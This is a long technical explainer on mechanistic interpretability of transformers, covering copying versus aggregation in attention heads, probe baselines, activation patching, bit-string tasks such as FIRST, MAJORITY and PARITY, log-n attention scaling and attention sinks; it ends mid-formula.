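# Copying an early token or aggregating a sequence: how transformer interpretability tells them apart

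## Copying and aggregation in a transformer, and why a probe cannot separate them

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all of today's language models. It reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and after each token it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Interpretability researchers study how the network gets from the text to the prediction. They often find that the numbers inside the network late in a text reflect some property of the whole text, such as whether a film review is favourable or what a list of figures adds up to.

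Such a finding could mean that the network combined many tokens to arrive at the property, or that it carried forward one early token that reveals it. For example, a review that opens with "Dreadful" is nearly always a bad review, so a network that only carried that word to the end could pass the usual test about as well as one that combined evidence from every sentence.

We number the positions in the text from 1. At each position, the transformer keeps a vector of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers, which researchers call the residual stream, or the state at that position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the state at any depth as the sum of the initial encoding of the token at that position and the outputs of all the layers so far.

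Feed-forward blocks and attention heads do the adding. Feed-forward blocks work on one position at a time. Attention heads move information between positions, and in this kind of language model they move it only forwards. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) gives the rule in matrix form, with a mask that makes the matrix of attention weights lower triangular, so position t receives information only from positions 1 to t. The state at position 1 therefore depends only on the first token, while the state at position 40 may depend on all of the first forty.

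### What one attention head adds

Elhage and colleagues break the work of a head into three steps. The head first multiplies the state at each position i by a matrix, which gives a value vector v(i). It then takes a weighted sum of those value vectors. Last, it multiplies the result by an output matrix W and adds the product to the state at position t. Written out, with a(t,i) for the attention weight from t to i:

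output at t = a(t,1)·v(1)W + a(t,2)·v(2)W + … + a(t,t)·v(t)W

The head calculates the weights separately. It derives a query vector from the state at t and a key vector from the state at each i, takes the dot product of the query with each key, and turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1. A head therefore has two jobs that one can study separately. The queries and keys determine how much each position contributes, and the value and output matrices determine what it contributes. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the same division.

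Copying and aggregation are two shapes this sum can take. In copying, one term accounts for nearly all of it, and the feature at position t is recoverable from the content of one source token. In aggregation many terms matter, and the feature depends on the content of many source tokens combined. Because every share is strictly positive, no head ever copies perfectly, and the difference is one of degree. A convenient measure of the degree is the effective number of sources. Let w(i) be the contribution of source i to the feature, a single number for how far its term pushes the state towards, say, "favourable". Then

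effective number = (|w(1)| + … + |w(t)|)² / (w(1)² + … + w(t)²)

Contributions of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 sum to 1 and their squares sum to 0.815, so the effective number is 1/0.815, or about 1.23. Eight equal contributions give an effective number of exactly 8. The formula uses absolute values because a source's contribution can be negative.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AdaRoPE*, compute the same quantity on attention weights only and call it effective length. They measured it on 1,024 text samples in Meta's open model Llama-3-8B. One head in the first layer had an effective length of a few hundred tokens, which grew roughly in proportion to the length of the text. A head in layer 29 stayed between about 1 and 2 however long the text was. They argue that heads that retrieve one particular item need an effective length that stays low and constant as the text grows, while heads that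 gather global statistics need one that is high and rising.

Attention weights alone are not enough to classify heads, partly because they leave out the size of the vectors they multiply. Suppose the source with weight 0.9 has a value vector a tenth as long as the other two, and all three point the same way. The contributions are then 0.09, 0.05 and 0.05, and the effective number of sources rises from 1.23 to 2.76. An attention sink, a token that draws heavy weight while carrying little content, is the extreme case. Ferrando and colleagues therefore prefer measures that include the length of the weighted vectors.

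Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, studied BERT, an older transformer whose heads attend to both earlier and later tokens. They found that once a sequence is longer than the dimension of a head's value vectors, 64 in BERT, infinitely many sets of attention weights produce the same output. The weights the model computed can still be inspected, but part of their pattern may have no effect on the head's output. After they subtracted that part, a large peak of attention on BERT's separator token in the middle layers disappeared.

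More relevant here, the same paper found that the state at position i is already a mixture of tokens by the time a later head draws on it. The token at i usually remained the largest single contributor to that state, but its share fell with every layer. A head with an effective number of 1 may therefore be copying from a position whose state already combines twenty tokens. In that case, the position is a relay and the aggregation happened in earlier layers. A head's attention weights show which *positions* it draws on, but the definitions above concern source *tokens*.

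### Copying from a place and copying by content

A head can copy from a fixed place, either the first position or the one just before the current position. It can also find its source by the token's identity, regardless of position.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies a circuit with one attention head that chooses its source by distance and another that chooses it by content. The first, a "previous token head", copies information from each token into the position after it. The second, an "induction head" in a later layer, uses this information to find where the current token occurred before, attends to the token that followed it there, and raises the probability of that token coming next. The token it attends to can be five tokens back or five hundred. Given a sequence in which A was followed by B, and then A again, the circuit favours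 B.

Putting a neutral word in front of "Dreadful" affects the two forms of copying differently. If the state late in a review simply tracks position 1, the extra word destroys the signal. If some head finds the first strongly emotive word and copies that, the extra word makes no difference, and a tester who has ruled out only position 1 could mistake the result for aggregation.

### A probe on a row of bits

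The standard test for what a state contains is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input from the model's internal states. The usual choice is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the state and compares it with a threshold. If the probe predicts the property accurately for inputs outside its training data, researchers conclude that the state contains the property.

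A toy case shows why a probe cannot separate copying from aggregation. Let the text be a row of n fair random bits, with n odd, and let the property be the majority, which is 1 if there are more ones than zeros and 0 otherwise. Suppose the state at the end of the text holds only a copy of the first bit. How well can a probe predict the majority from that state?

Set the first bit aside and look at the other n−1, an even number. They tie with probability C(n−1, (n−1)/2) / 2^(n−1), where C counts the ways to choose which half of them are ones. In a tie the first bit decides the matter, so it equals the majority for certain. Without a tie the other bits are ahead by at least two in one direction, the first bit cannot overturn them, and it agrees with the majority half of the time. Put together, the first bit equals the majority with probability

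1/2 + C(n−1, (n−1)/2) / 2^n

For n = 3 this is 0.75, for n = 9 it is 0.637, and for n = 101 it is still about 0.54. Each figure is a copy baseline, the accuracy one gets by predicting the feature from the early token alone. A probe that scores 0.75 on three bits has beaten chance by a wide margin and has given no evidence whatever of counting. (By symmetry any other single bit would do equally well, so the score doesn't identify the copied token either.)

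The table lists every case for three bits, encoding a one as +1 and a zero as −1. For each case, it gives the sum produced by a head with weights 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and the sum produced by a head with three equal weights.

| Bits | First bit | Majority | Sum, weights 0.9 / 0.05 / 0.05 | Sum, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | −1.0 | −1.00 |
| 001 | 0 | 0 | −0.9 | −0.33 |
| 010 | 0 | 0 | −0.9 | −0.33 |
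| 011 | 0 | 1 | −0.8 | +0.33 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | +0.8 | −0.33 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 | +0.9 | +0.33 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 | +0.9 | +0.33 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | +1.0 | +1.00 |

With a threshold at zero, the first head always gives the first bit and the second always gives the majority. They agree on six of the eight rows and differ only on 011 and 100, where the first bit disagrees with the majority. On those two rows, only the aggregating head is right. The general method is to score the probe separately on the disagreeing sequences, because the overall score hides poor performance on them. With nine bits, a probe that gets 95% of the agreeing sequences right but only 54% of the disagreeing ones still scores 80% overall.

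A probe trained to predict the majority wouldn't leave its threshold at zero. On the first head's sums in the table, it would move the threshold to between 0.8 and 0.9, get the input 100 right as well, and score seven out of eight. That is above the copy baseline, even though the head's effective number is only 1.23. In a real network, noise from everything else in the state might well hide a gap of 0.1, but beating the baseline still only shows that some information beyond the first token has reached the state. A few tokens are enough to beat it. With nine bits, the majority of the first three predicts the majority of all nine with probability 0.715, against 0.637 for one bit alone.

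The disagreeing sequences are also harder. Among rows of nine bits, the average margin between ones and zeros is 2.0 where the first bit disagrees with the majority and 2.7 where it agrees. A model that counts with some noise will do worse when the margin is smaller, so a drop in accuracy on the disagreeing set does not prove copying. An accuracy well below one half is much stronger evidence, because noise alone would lower a counting model's accuracy towards one half but not below it.

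The comparison is also harder with real text because we can't calculate the baseline as we can for fair bits. For the sentiment of reviews, we have to measure it by training a classifier on the early token alone, and it may be far higher than 0.64. If the opening word alone predicted the label for 80% of the reviews in a dataset, a probe with 82% accuracy would provide almost no evidence of aggregation.

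### Probes that do the combining themselves

So far the probe has read a single state at one position, but many probes in current use pool the states from all positions. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and they write out the common designs in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. The mean-pooled linear probe computes a score for each token's state and averages the scores. The attention probe uses a weighted average instead. It scores each state against a learned query vector, converts the scores into weights that sum to 1, and applies those weights to what it takes from each token. Its formula is nearly the same as an attention head's.

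The mean-pooled probe predicts the majority bit in the row with 100% accuracy even when the network has no attention heads and each state holds only its own bit. The probe does all the aggregation by averaging the scores, and the average is positive exactly when ones outnumber zeros.

A single-position probe can also do the aggregation itself. If several heads have copied several bits into separate directions of one state, a linear probe can add them up and recover the majority. In that case the tokens' information had at least reached that position, which a pooling probe does not establish.

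The gap between the two designs can be large. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the internal states of DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The probes predicted, partway through the reasoning, which of four options the model would eventually choose on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Redux test. They scored each probe at every point in the text and averaged the scores within each question, then across questions. The attention probe reached 87.98%. A linear probe on single positions, trained with the same settings, reached 31.85%, where chance is about 28%.

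Boppana and colleagues infer that the model does not maintain its answer at every token, and that its "belief state" changes at specific tokens. The numbers fit this inference, because the average over positions can be low even if a few positions hold the full answer, and an attention probe can learn to put its weight on those positions. But the numbers fit another explanation equally well, in which no position holds the answer, many hold a fragment of the evidence, and the probe's weighted sum combines the fragments.

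To test whether the probe works out the answer itself, they trained an identical attention probe on random labels. It scored 28.24%, which is chance, and from this they conclude that their probes read information out "rather than performing separate extra computation". The control does rule out a procedure that scores highly on whatever labels it is trained on, for instance because some options are more common than others. But it does not rule out computation by the probe, because a random label has no relation to the question, so no computation could predict it on new questions. In the row-of-bits example, the mean-pooled probe would score 50% on new sequences if trained on random labels, even though the same probe does all the counting when trained on the true labels.

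A weighted average is very unlikely to have solved hundreds of exam questions on its own, so DeepSeek-R1 surely did most of the computation. It remains unclear whether the model or the probe did the final step of combining, and telling copying from aggregation depends on knowing which did.

Looking at the probe's own weights helps somewhat. EleutherAI, a research group that published code for attention probes, measured how evenly the weights spread over the text and found that the spread depended heavily on the dataset and generally grew with the number of heads in the probe. Among the simpler designs, mean-pooled probes generally did better than last-token probes on one collection of datasets and worse on another. An attention probe should in principle do at least as well as a last-token probe, which is the special case with all the weight on the final position. On the second collection,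 however, it was not clearly better, and the results were noisy. A gap in accuracy between two probe designs may therefore reflect how well each one trained as much as where the information is.

### Replacing a state

Even a perfect probe shows only that a state contains information, not that the network uses it. Activation patching tests whether the network does. The researcher runs the model on one input and stores an internal state, then runs the model on a second input, replaces the corresponding state with the stored one, and measures how much the output changes.

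The meaning of a patching result depends on the choice of the two inputs. Suppose a model has to report the majority of three bits. The inputs 011 and 111 differ in the first bit but have the same majority, so if patching the final state from 111 into the run on 011 changes the answer from 0 to 1, that state was carrying the first bit. The inputs 100 and 110 have the same first bit but different majorities, so they test whether the state carries the majority. Patching between two arbitrary inputs would change everything in the state at once and show only that the state matters. Ferrando and colleagues also warn that replacing a state with zeros or noise can push the network into conditions that never occur in normal use.

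Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used pairs of this sort to separate copying by place from copying by content. Their first text pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and asks what Tim loves. The second pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks what Ann loves. They took the state at the last token of the second text and put it into the run on the first. If the state carries a place ("the second pair"), the model should now answer "jam". If it carries the name in the question, Ann, it should answer "ale". If it points directly at the answer word, the result should be "pie", and if the patch does nothing, the model should stay with "tea". Each hypothesis predicts a different word. (The "pie" case has a weakness that Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out and tested separately: the state might already contain the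 finished answer, with no pointer involved.)

They also ran longer texts with twenty groups of three items each. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, position alone determined the answer for groups at the very beginning or end of the list. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour. A test that always put the decisive token first would have detected copying from a position and missed most of what the model does elsewhere.

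The balance also varies between models. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, repeated the procedure on 22 open models and counted how often each hypothesis predicted the answer. Among the answers that one of the three hypotheses explained, place accounted for 65% in Qwen2.5 72B and 22% in Gemma-4 2B. Place had the largest share in all thirteen models that apply the same rotary position encoding in every layer, and in none of the nine that vary it across layers.

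To check that this was the cause, they compared small models trained identically except for their position encoding. Two of the designs differed only in whether the layers that attend to the whole text had position encoding. The ratio of answers based on position to answers based on content was 0.40 with the encoding and 0.14 without it. After further training on longer texts, the ratios were 0.27 and 0.13.

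## First symbol, majority and parity: three tasks whose answer is known

Researchers who study transformers mathematically use simple tasks on strings of bits, where the task's definition determines how many tokens the answer depends on. With film reviews, nobody knows this number beforehand. The FIRST task is to decide whether the string starts with a 1, which depends on only one token. MAJORITY is to decide whether the string has more ones than zeros, and PARITY is to decide whether the number of ones is odd. Both depend on every token. A method for telling copying from aggregation should at least get these three tasks right.

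The tasks also differ in average sensitivity, which is the number of positions where flipping the bit would change the answer, averaged over all strings of length n. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) reports that average sensitivity grows in proportion to n for PARITY and to √n for MAJORITY, and never exceeds k for a function of only k bits. For MAJORITY with odd n, flipping a bit changes the answer only when the other n−1 bits tie, so the average sensitivity is exactly n times the tie probability worked out earlier.

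| Task | Accuracy from the first bit alone, n = 9 | Average sensitivity, n = 9 | Average sensitivity, n = 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIRST | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| MAJORITY | 0.64 | 2.5 | 8.0 |
| PARITY | 0.50 | 9 | 101 |

PARITY would be the ideal test if transformers weren't so bad at learning it. Any n−1 of the bits predict the parity no better than chance, so a probe that beats chance on new strings proves that information from every token has reached the state. On MAJORITY, a probe needs an accuracy above 0.86 for nine bits and above 0.96 for 101 to prove this, because any n−1 bits determine the majority unless they tie. Beating chance on PARITY still doesn't prove that the model computes parity. With three bits, for example, the opposite of the majority bit equals the parity in six of the eight possible strings.

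### How far one symbol can move the output

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved a limit on the influence of any single token. In a transformer with ordinary soft attention, where every attention weight is positive, swapping one symbol anywhere except at the last position changes the final state at the last position by at most a constant divided by the input length n. The model gives its answer from that final state.

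The proof assumes that the number of layers and the parameters stay fixed as n grows. It also assumes that the feed-forward blocks are Lipschitz, meaning that a small change in their input produces at most a proportionally small change in their output. Finally, it assumes that the states stay within a fixed size, which keeps all attention scores between −A and A for some constant A. No single attention weight can then exceed e^(2A)/(n−1).

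The argument then goes layer by layer. The state at the swapped position may change by a constant amount. Every other position receives that change only through an attention weight of order 1/n, so its own state changes by order 1/n. In the next layer, a head again gives the swapped position a weight of order 1/n and averages over the other positions, which have each changed by order 1/n, so the total change is still of order 1/n. Each layer increases the constant factor, but the number of layers is fixed.

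The bound applies to both FIRST and PARITY, because in each task changing one symbol can reverse the right answer. It limits the model's confidence but not its accuracy. On long strings, the probabilities for "yes" and "no" must both approach one half, but the right answer may still always have the higher probability. Hahn explains that proving a comparable limit on accuracy would settle a long-open problem in complexity theory.

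He did prove such a limit for hard attention, an idealisation in which each head puts all its weight on the highest-scoring position. Fixing a small share of the input bits can make such a network's output depend on a number of the remaining bits that doesn't grow with n. This rules out PARITY. It also rules out MAJORITY, because fixing a tenth of the bits leaves the majority undecided. FIRST is easy for hard attention, because one head can select position 1.

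The soft-attention bound may matter little at the lengths people use, because its constant can be very large. If scores range from −5 to 5, e^(2A) is about 22,000, and a head can still put half its weight on one token among 22,000. Hahn points out that for any fixed maximum length one can build a transformer that makes no errors, and that his results need not be conclusive about real systems.

### Solving FIRST and PARITY by hand

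In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) give explicit parameters for transformers that solve FIRST and PARITY at every input length. They add a special token before the string and take the answer from that token's state. The attention heads attend in both directions, and the length n includes the added token.

Their network for FIRST has two layers. In the first, a feed-forward block computes a number that is 1 only at position 1 and only if the bit there is 1. In the second, a head gives position 1 a score of c and every other position a score of 0. The value at position 1 is +1/2 for a one and −1/2 for a zero, and all other values are exactly zero. The result is

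± 1/2 · e^c / (e^c + n − 1)

with the sign always correct. With c = 3 and n = 1,000, the network gives the right answer a probability of about 0.502. The attention weight on position 1 is only 0.02, yet the effective number of sources is exactly 1, because the other 98% of the weight falls on values of zero. This is pure copying, but an attention map would make it look like the opposite.

PARITY also takes two layers:

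- A head in layer 1 attends equally to all positions. It delivers k/n, where k is the number of ones, and also 1/n, which it gets by averaging a marker that only the added token carries.
- The feed-forward block at each position i compares i with k, using an encoding of the position that includes i/n. It writes 1/n into the state if i = k and 0 otherwise.
- In layer 2, one head favours odd positions and another favours even ones. The network subtracts the second result from the first, and the difference is positive exactly when k is odd.

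Take the string 00100. It contains a single one, so k = 1, and the block writes its mark at position 1. Everything the layer-2 heads deliver therefore comes from position 1, whose own token is a 0. Layer 1 has already combined every token in the string, and position 1 relays the result. A researcher who examined only layer 2 would find a single source at the start of the string and might report copying from the first token. With 01100, the mark would move to position 2.

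Chiang and Cholak implemented both networks and found perfect accuracy on strings of up to 1,000 bits. The networks' confidence was very low, as the bound requires. For even n, the PARITY output has magnitude 2·tanh(c)/n², so with c = 1 and n = 100 the right answer gets a probability of 0.50004. Layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales each state to a common size, can restore full confidence in theory. But real implementations add a small constant to the divisor for numerical stability, so confidence still becomes very low on long strings.

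The encoding i/n has to change whenever the length does. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) removes this dependence with a three-layer network. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) does so with four layers, in a design that also works when attention runs only backwards, as in current language models. It also proves that one layer is never enough, because the average sensitivity of a one-layer network grows only about as fast as √n, which is enough for MAJORITY but not for PARITY.

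Training may not find such networks even though they exist. Chiang and Cholak tried many settings for PARITY, and none worked. When they slightly changed the one parameter that computes k/n in their own solution, the error rose and fell so rapidly that gradient descent would be very unlikely to recover the original value. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, give a general reason: a transformer that fits a highly sensitive function must be in a very steep minimum of the training loss. In their experiments, the loss landscape grew steeper with input length for PARITY but did not change significantly for MAJORITY.

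Transformers learn both a copying task and an aggregation task, so learnability doesn't separate the two. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) shows experimentally that trained transformers reliably learn both FIRST and MAJORITY at moderate lengths. It also proves that a transformer with uniformly random parameters almost surely fails FIRST once strings are long enough, even though the task only requires copying one bit.

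### A copying head that turns into a counting head

The fading in the FIRST network comes from the attention weights alone. Suppose a head gives one fixed position a score that is s higher than all the others, which are equal. The exponentials in the attention formula are then e^s for that position and 1 for each of the other n−1, so the weight is

e^s / (e^s + n − 1)

With s = 3, the weight is 0.69 at n = 10, 0.17 at n = 100 and 0.02 at n = 1,000. To keep the weight at 0.69 with 1,000 tokens, s would have to rise to 7.7.

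In the hand-built network this does not reduce accuracy, because the other positions contribute nothing. Chiang and Cholak doubt that training could produce exact zeros, since embeddings are initialized randomly in every dimension. They therefore consider a flawed one-layer version in which every position contributes its own bit, as +1/2 or −1/2. Position 1 has e^c times the weight of each other position, so the output is guaranteed to have the right sign only when e^c is greater than n−1.

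The table below shows what this head does on random bit strings of increasing length, with c = 3, so that position 1 has about 20 votes. The middle columns show how often the head's output matches the first bit and how often it matches the majority.

| n | Weight on position 1 | Matches first bit | Matches majority | Effective number of sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 | 100% | 64% | 2 |
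| 100 | 0.17 | 98% | 56% | 28 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 74% | 78% | 740 |

At n = 10 this is a copying head, and its 64% agreement with the majority is just the copy baseline. At n = 1,000, with the same parameters, it predicts the majority slightly better than it predicts the first bit. Whether the head copies or aggregates therefore depends on the input length, and a verdict reached on short inputs may not hold for long ones.

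Training results are consistent with this. Chiang and Cholak trained small transformers on FIRST with strings of length 10, 30, 100 or 300 and tested them all at length 1,000. Accuracy was imperfect, and the models trained at length 10 did hardly better than guessing. The shorter the training strings, the less attention the models gave to the first position of the test strings. But these models had two layers and learned values, and the one-layer formula is only a thought experiment about what they might have learned.

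### Multiplying the scores by log n

Their remedy was to multiply every attention score by the natural logarithm of n. Since e^(s·log n) equals n^s, the weight on the favoured position becomes

n^s / (n^s + n − 1)

and the outcome now depends on whether s is above or below 1. If s = 1 the weight stays just above one half at every length. Above 1 it approaches 1 as n grows, and below 1 it still falls to zero. In the flawed head with c = 1, position 1 now has n votes against n−1 for all the others together, so they can never outvote it.

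With this change the small models learned FIRST perfectly from every training length. Chiang and Cholak also tried it on English-to-Vietnamese translation. When they trained on sentences of at most 20 tokens and tested on longer ones, the change raised the BLEU score, a standard measure of overlap with a reference translation, from 11.4 to 12.4. When training and test sentences had the same range of lengths, it made no significant difference (32.6 without it and 32.5 with it).

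Since those experiments in 2022, logarithmic scaling has come into use in large models. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, analyse a simplified model in which too small a factor makes all tokens collapse into one direction and too large a factor stops them from interacting. The boundary between the two is at log n, which they offer as a justification for the scaling in YaRN, a method for extending a model's context, and in Alibaba's Qwen models. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) compares the scaling options on finding one planted sentence in a long text. A constant factor of 1.5 helped the model handle longer texts fairly well, and a factor that grew with the logarithm of the position helped more. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes failures of retrieval from very large document collections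 to the same dilution, and considers logarithmic scaling among the remedies.

The scaling also affects aggregating heads. A head whose scores are all zero is unaffected, but real heads are never that even. A difference of 0.2 between two scores makes one weight 1.6 times the other at n = 10 and 4.0 times at n = 1,000. Wang and colleagues argue that applying one factor to all heads is not enough, because different heads have different requirements. Whether a model has such scaling matters when testing across lengths, because it changes how quickly a copied signal should fade.

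### Accuracy against length

According to the dilution formula, a signal copied from a fixed position can weaken as the input gets longer. An aggregated signal can weaken too, so a drop in accuracy on longer inputs is not enough on its own to show that the model was copying.

A head that attends equally to all positions outputs the average of the bits, coded as +1 and −1. For random strings, the difference between the number of ones and zeros grows like √n, so after division by n the average size of the signal shrinks like 1/√n. It is 0.27 at n = 9, 0.08 at n = 101 and 0.025 at n = 1,001. On the same scale and with s = 3, the copied signal of the clean FIRST head is 0.020 at n = 1,001. If the rest of the network adds a fixed amount of noise, the accuracy of both models falls with length and ends up near 50%.

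Holding the share of ones constant keeps the majority signal from shrinking. In strings with 60% ones, the average is +0.2 at every length, while a copied signal without logarithmic scaling still fades. The average stays the same because attention weights always sum to 1. Yu and Ha (2026), in *What Softmax Throws Away*, set out the algebra for models of networks that change over time. If every input item appears r times instead of once, the weighted sum and the total it is divided by both grow r-fold, so their ratio is unchanged. Three ones in five bits and 300 in 500 therefore give the same average. That average is enough for MAJORITY, but a model that has to report the number of ones also needs information about the length, such as the 1/n in the PARITY network.

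Even with the share of ones held constant, a flat curve could come from either an aggregating head or a copying head with logarithmic scaling, so the test strings must also include some whose first bit differs from the majority.

A pretrained language model's accuracy on these tasks also reflects its training data. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra et al., 2025) tested Llama and Qwen models on several pure retrieval or copying tasks, with inputs of 10 to 50 tokens. In one, the model had to find the first earlier occurrence of a given token and return the token that followed it. In another, it had to copy a string with repeated tokens. Theory predicts that a transformer trained from scratch will generalise to longer inputs on the first task but not the second. The pretrained models did poorly on the first and nearly perfectly on the second.

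The copying errors did appear on nonsense paragraphs of about 500 tokens. They began mostly at tokens with several different successors in the text, where a head that attends to earlier occurrences has more than one possible match. A copying model can therefore lose accuracy on longer texts even without dilution, because longer texts contain more repeats.

### Two small trained models

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trained two-layer transformers on a three-symbol version of MAJORITY. Each sequence starts with ten random tokens. Each of the next ten tokens is the most frequent symbol in the first ten, or is drawn from the tied symbols if there was a tie. The transformers were trained only to predict the next token.

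Only the eleventh token requires the model to count, because from the twelfth on, repeating the eleventh is always a permissible answer. Rofin and colleagues report an accuracy of 1.00 on the eleventh token across ten training runs. Copying the first token would be correct in 56% of cases, the share of random ten-token sequences in which that token is among the most frequent, so the model must be aggregating.

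They then trained linear probes at every position, on the state after the first layer, to read off the most frequent token so far. During the first ten positions, this feature doesn't help predict the next token, which is random. They propose two reasons the model might compute it there anyway. Under "pre-caching", the errors at later positions train earlier states to hold information that later heads will use. Under "circuit sharing", the model computes the feature early because the same parameters operate at every position, including those where the feature is needed.

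To test this, they blocked one or both routes in training. They cut the training signal that flows back from later positions to earlier states, used separate parameters for the two halves of the sequence, or did both. The probes on the early positions gave their most fragile results with both routes blocked, and reopening either route improved them. The model with both routes blocked still got the eleventh token right 96% of the time.

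In a companion task that involved a copied feature, the second half consisted of the symbols that had most often followed the token A, so the model first had to record at each position whether the *preceding* token was A. Models reached 0.99 or better with pre-caching but only 0.76 without it. This fits the idea that a relay, which stores something of no use at its own position, develops only if the loss at later positions can train it.

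For the question of copying, the probe results must be interpreted more carefully than the accuracy on the eleventh token. At position 1 the first token is necessarily the most frequent so far, and at position 2 it is the most frequent or tied. It is among the most frequent in 78% of sequences at position 3, and in the 56% mentioned above by position 10. A probe at an early position can therefore score well on "majority so far" by reading a copy of the first token. Rofin and colleagues were asking a different question and did not compare their probes, which they score by correlation, with this falling baseline. Anyone reusing the design should compute the baseline for each position.

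The other model is simpler and doesn't fit the two-way division. In *InfoFlow*, Yu, Bao and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with one layer and one head to output the sum of the first three tokens in a sequence of ten, where each token was a pair of random numbers. It learned this almost without error. After training, it put 1/3 of its attention on each of the first three positions and almost none on the other seven, whatever the values of the tokens.

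By the definitions used here this is aggregation, and the effective number of sources is 3 if the three contributions are equal. But it draws only on fixed early positions, so most of the sequence is irrelevant, as with copying. Replacing tokens 4 to 10 doesn't change the output, while replacing token 1 changes it by as much as the token changed. A researcher who ran only those two tests would conclude that the model copies the first token, and would find the mistake only by also changing token 2 or 3.

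It helps to record the number of contributing tokens separately from whether their positions are fixed, because a single source can vary in position, as other experiments by Yu and colleagues show. In two-layer models without position encoding, they tried to recover from a token's state the token to which a first-layer head had given its highest score. In a model with six heads per layer, training cut the recovery error from between 0.32 and 0.49 to about 0.03. For the token with the second-highest score, the error was about 0.4 both before and after training. These heads pass on one token, selected by its content.

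The number of contributing tokens should also be estimated from many inputs. Suppose the first three numbers in the summing task are 2.0, 0.3 and −0.1. The head weights them equally, but the effective number of sources for that one sequence is 1.4, and someone who looked at nothing else would mistake the summing for copying.

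## The first token as an attention sink: high attention without copying

The hand-built FIRST network copied a bit with an attention weight of only 0.02. In trained language models, by contrast, heads commonly use the first token as an attention sink, giving it most of their attention weight but copying almost no information from it.

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 200 studies, reports that the first token receives the largest weight in 98% of heads in Llama and other widely used models. A large weight on the first token is therefore weak evidence of copying. Even if every copying head gave the first token its largest weight, about 98% of the other heads would too, so seeing this in a particular head multiplies the odds that it copies by at most about 1.02.

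The head could still be copying a feature from a first token that receives high attention. Checking this requires examining what information the head moves from that token.

### Why the weight collects there

Softmax, the function that produces attention weights, makes them sum to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when nothing earlier in the text is relevant to the current token. The first token is a convenient place because every later position can attend to it. It is also unusually stable, since no other token updates its state through attention, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out. If its value vector is close to zero, the weight it receives adds almost nothing to the head's output.

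*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that works this way. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends to it sharply. Otherwise it attends to the first token. The first token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest, so the head has almost no effect unless it attends to an apostrophe.

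"Why do LLMs attend to the first token?" argues that attention sinks are useful because they slow down mixing. Every layer of attention blends the states at different positions, and after too many layers the states become hard to tell apart. The paper therefore predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts, and it finds both. In Llama 3.1 405B, about 80% of heads form strong sinks.

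Many models put a special marker at position 1 to show where the text begins, so the opening word is at position 2. The marker is the same in every text, and so are the state and the value vectors at position 1. The weight a head gives the marker can vary between texts, but however high it is, the head cannot copy any feature of a film review from that position.

The main difficulty arises in models without a start-of-sequence marker, such as OLMo, an open model discussed in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024). In these models, the sink and the opening word are the same token.

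Some researchers think sinks do store information. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes two views, one that a sink is a null position for heads with nothing relevant to attend to, and the other that it holds information the model collects later. Position 1 can't hold information about later tokens, but a later sink could hold information about the tokens before it. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that read both images and text, cites work on sinks at uninformative image patches and an analysis claiming that the sink encodes global information. If that information concerns the rest of the input, it must be stored at a later sink, which would then be a relay.

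### From weights to contributions

A head might give the first token an attention weight of 0.8 and two later tokens 0.1 each. If the first token's value vector has a norm (length) of 0.05 and the other two have a norm of 1, the first token adds a vector of length 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, while each of the others adds one of length 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The effective number of sources is 1.5 when calculated from the attention weights alone, which looks like copying, but 2.7 when calculated from the weights times the norms.

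Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, introduced this correction. They ran 992 Wikipedia passages through BERT and compared each attention weight with the norm of the vector it multiplied. For BERT's separator token, the rank correlation between the two was −0.69, so the heads that attended to it most tended to take the shortest vectors from it. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. By weights alone BERT seemed preoccupied with separators and punctuation, and by weight times norm these tokens contributed little. (Earlier researchers had noticed that changing the weights on the separator hardly affected BERT's predictions, which this explains.)

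Norms still leave out direction. Two long vectors that point opposite ways cancel, and a measure based on length counts both as large contributions. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, add the missing factor. Let v(i) be the value vector of source i after multiplication by the output matrix, and let o be the head's total output at position t. The contribution weight of source i is

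a(t,i) × |v(i)| / |o| × cos(v(i), o)

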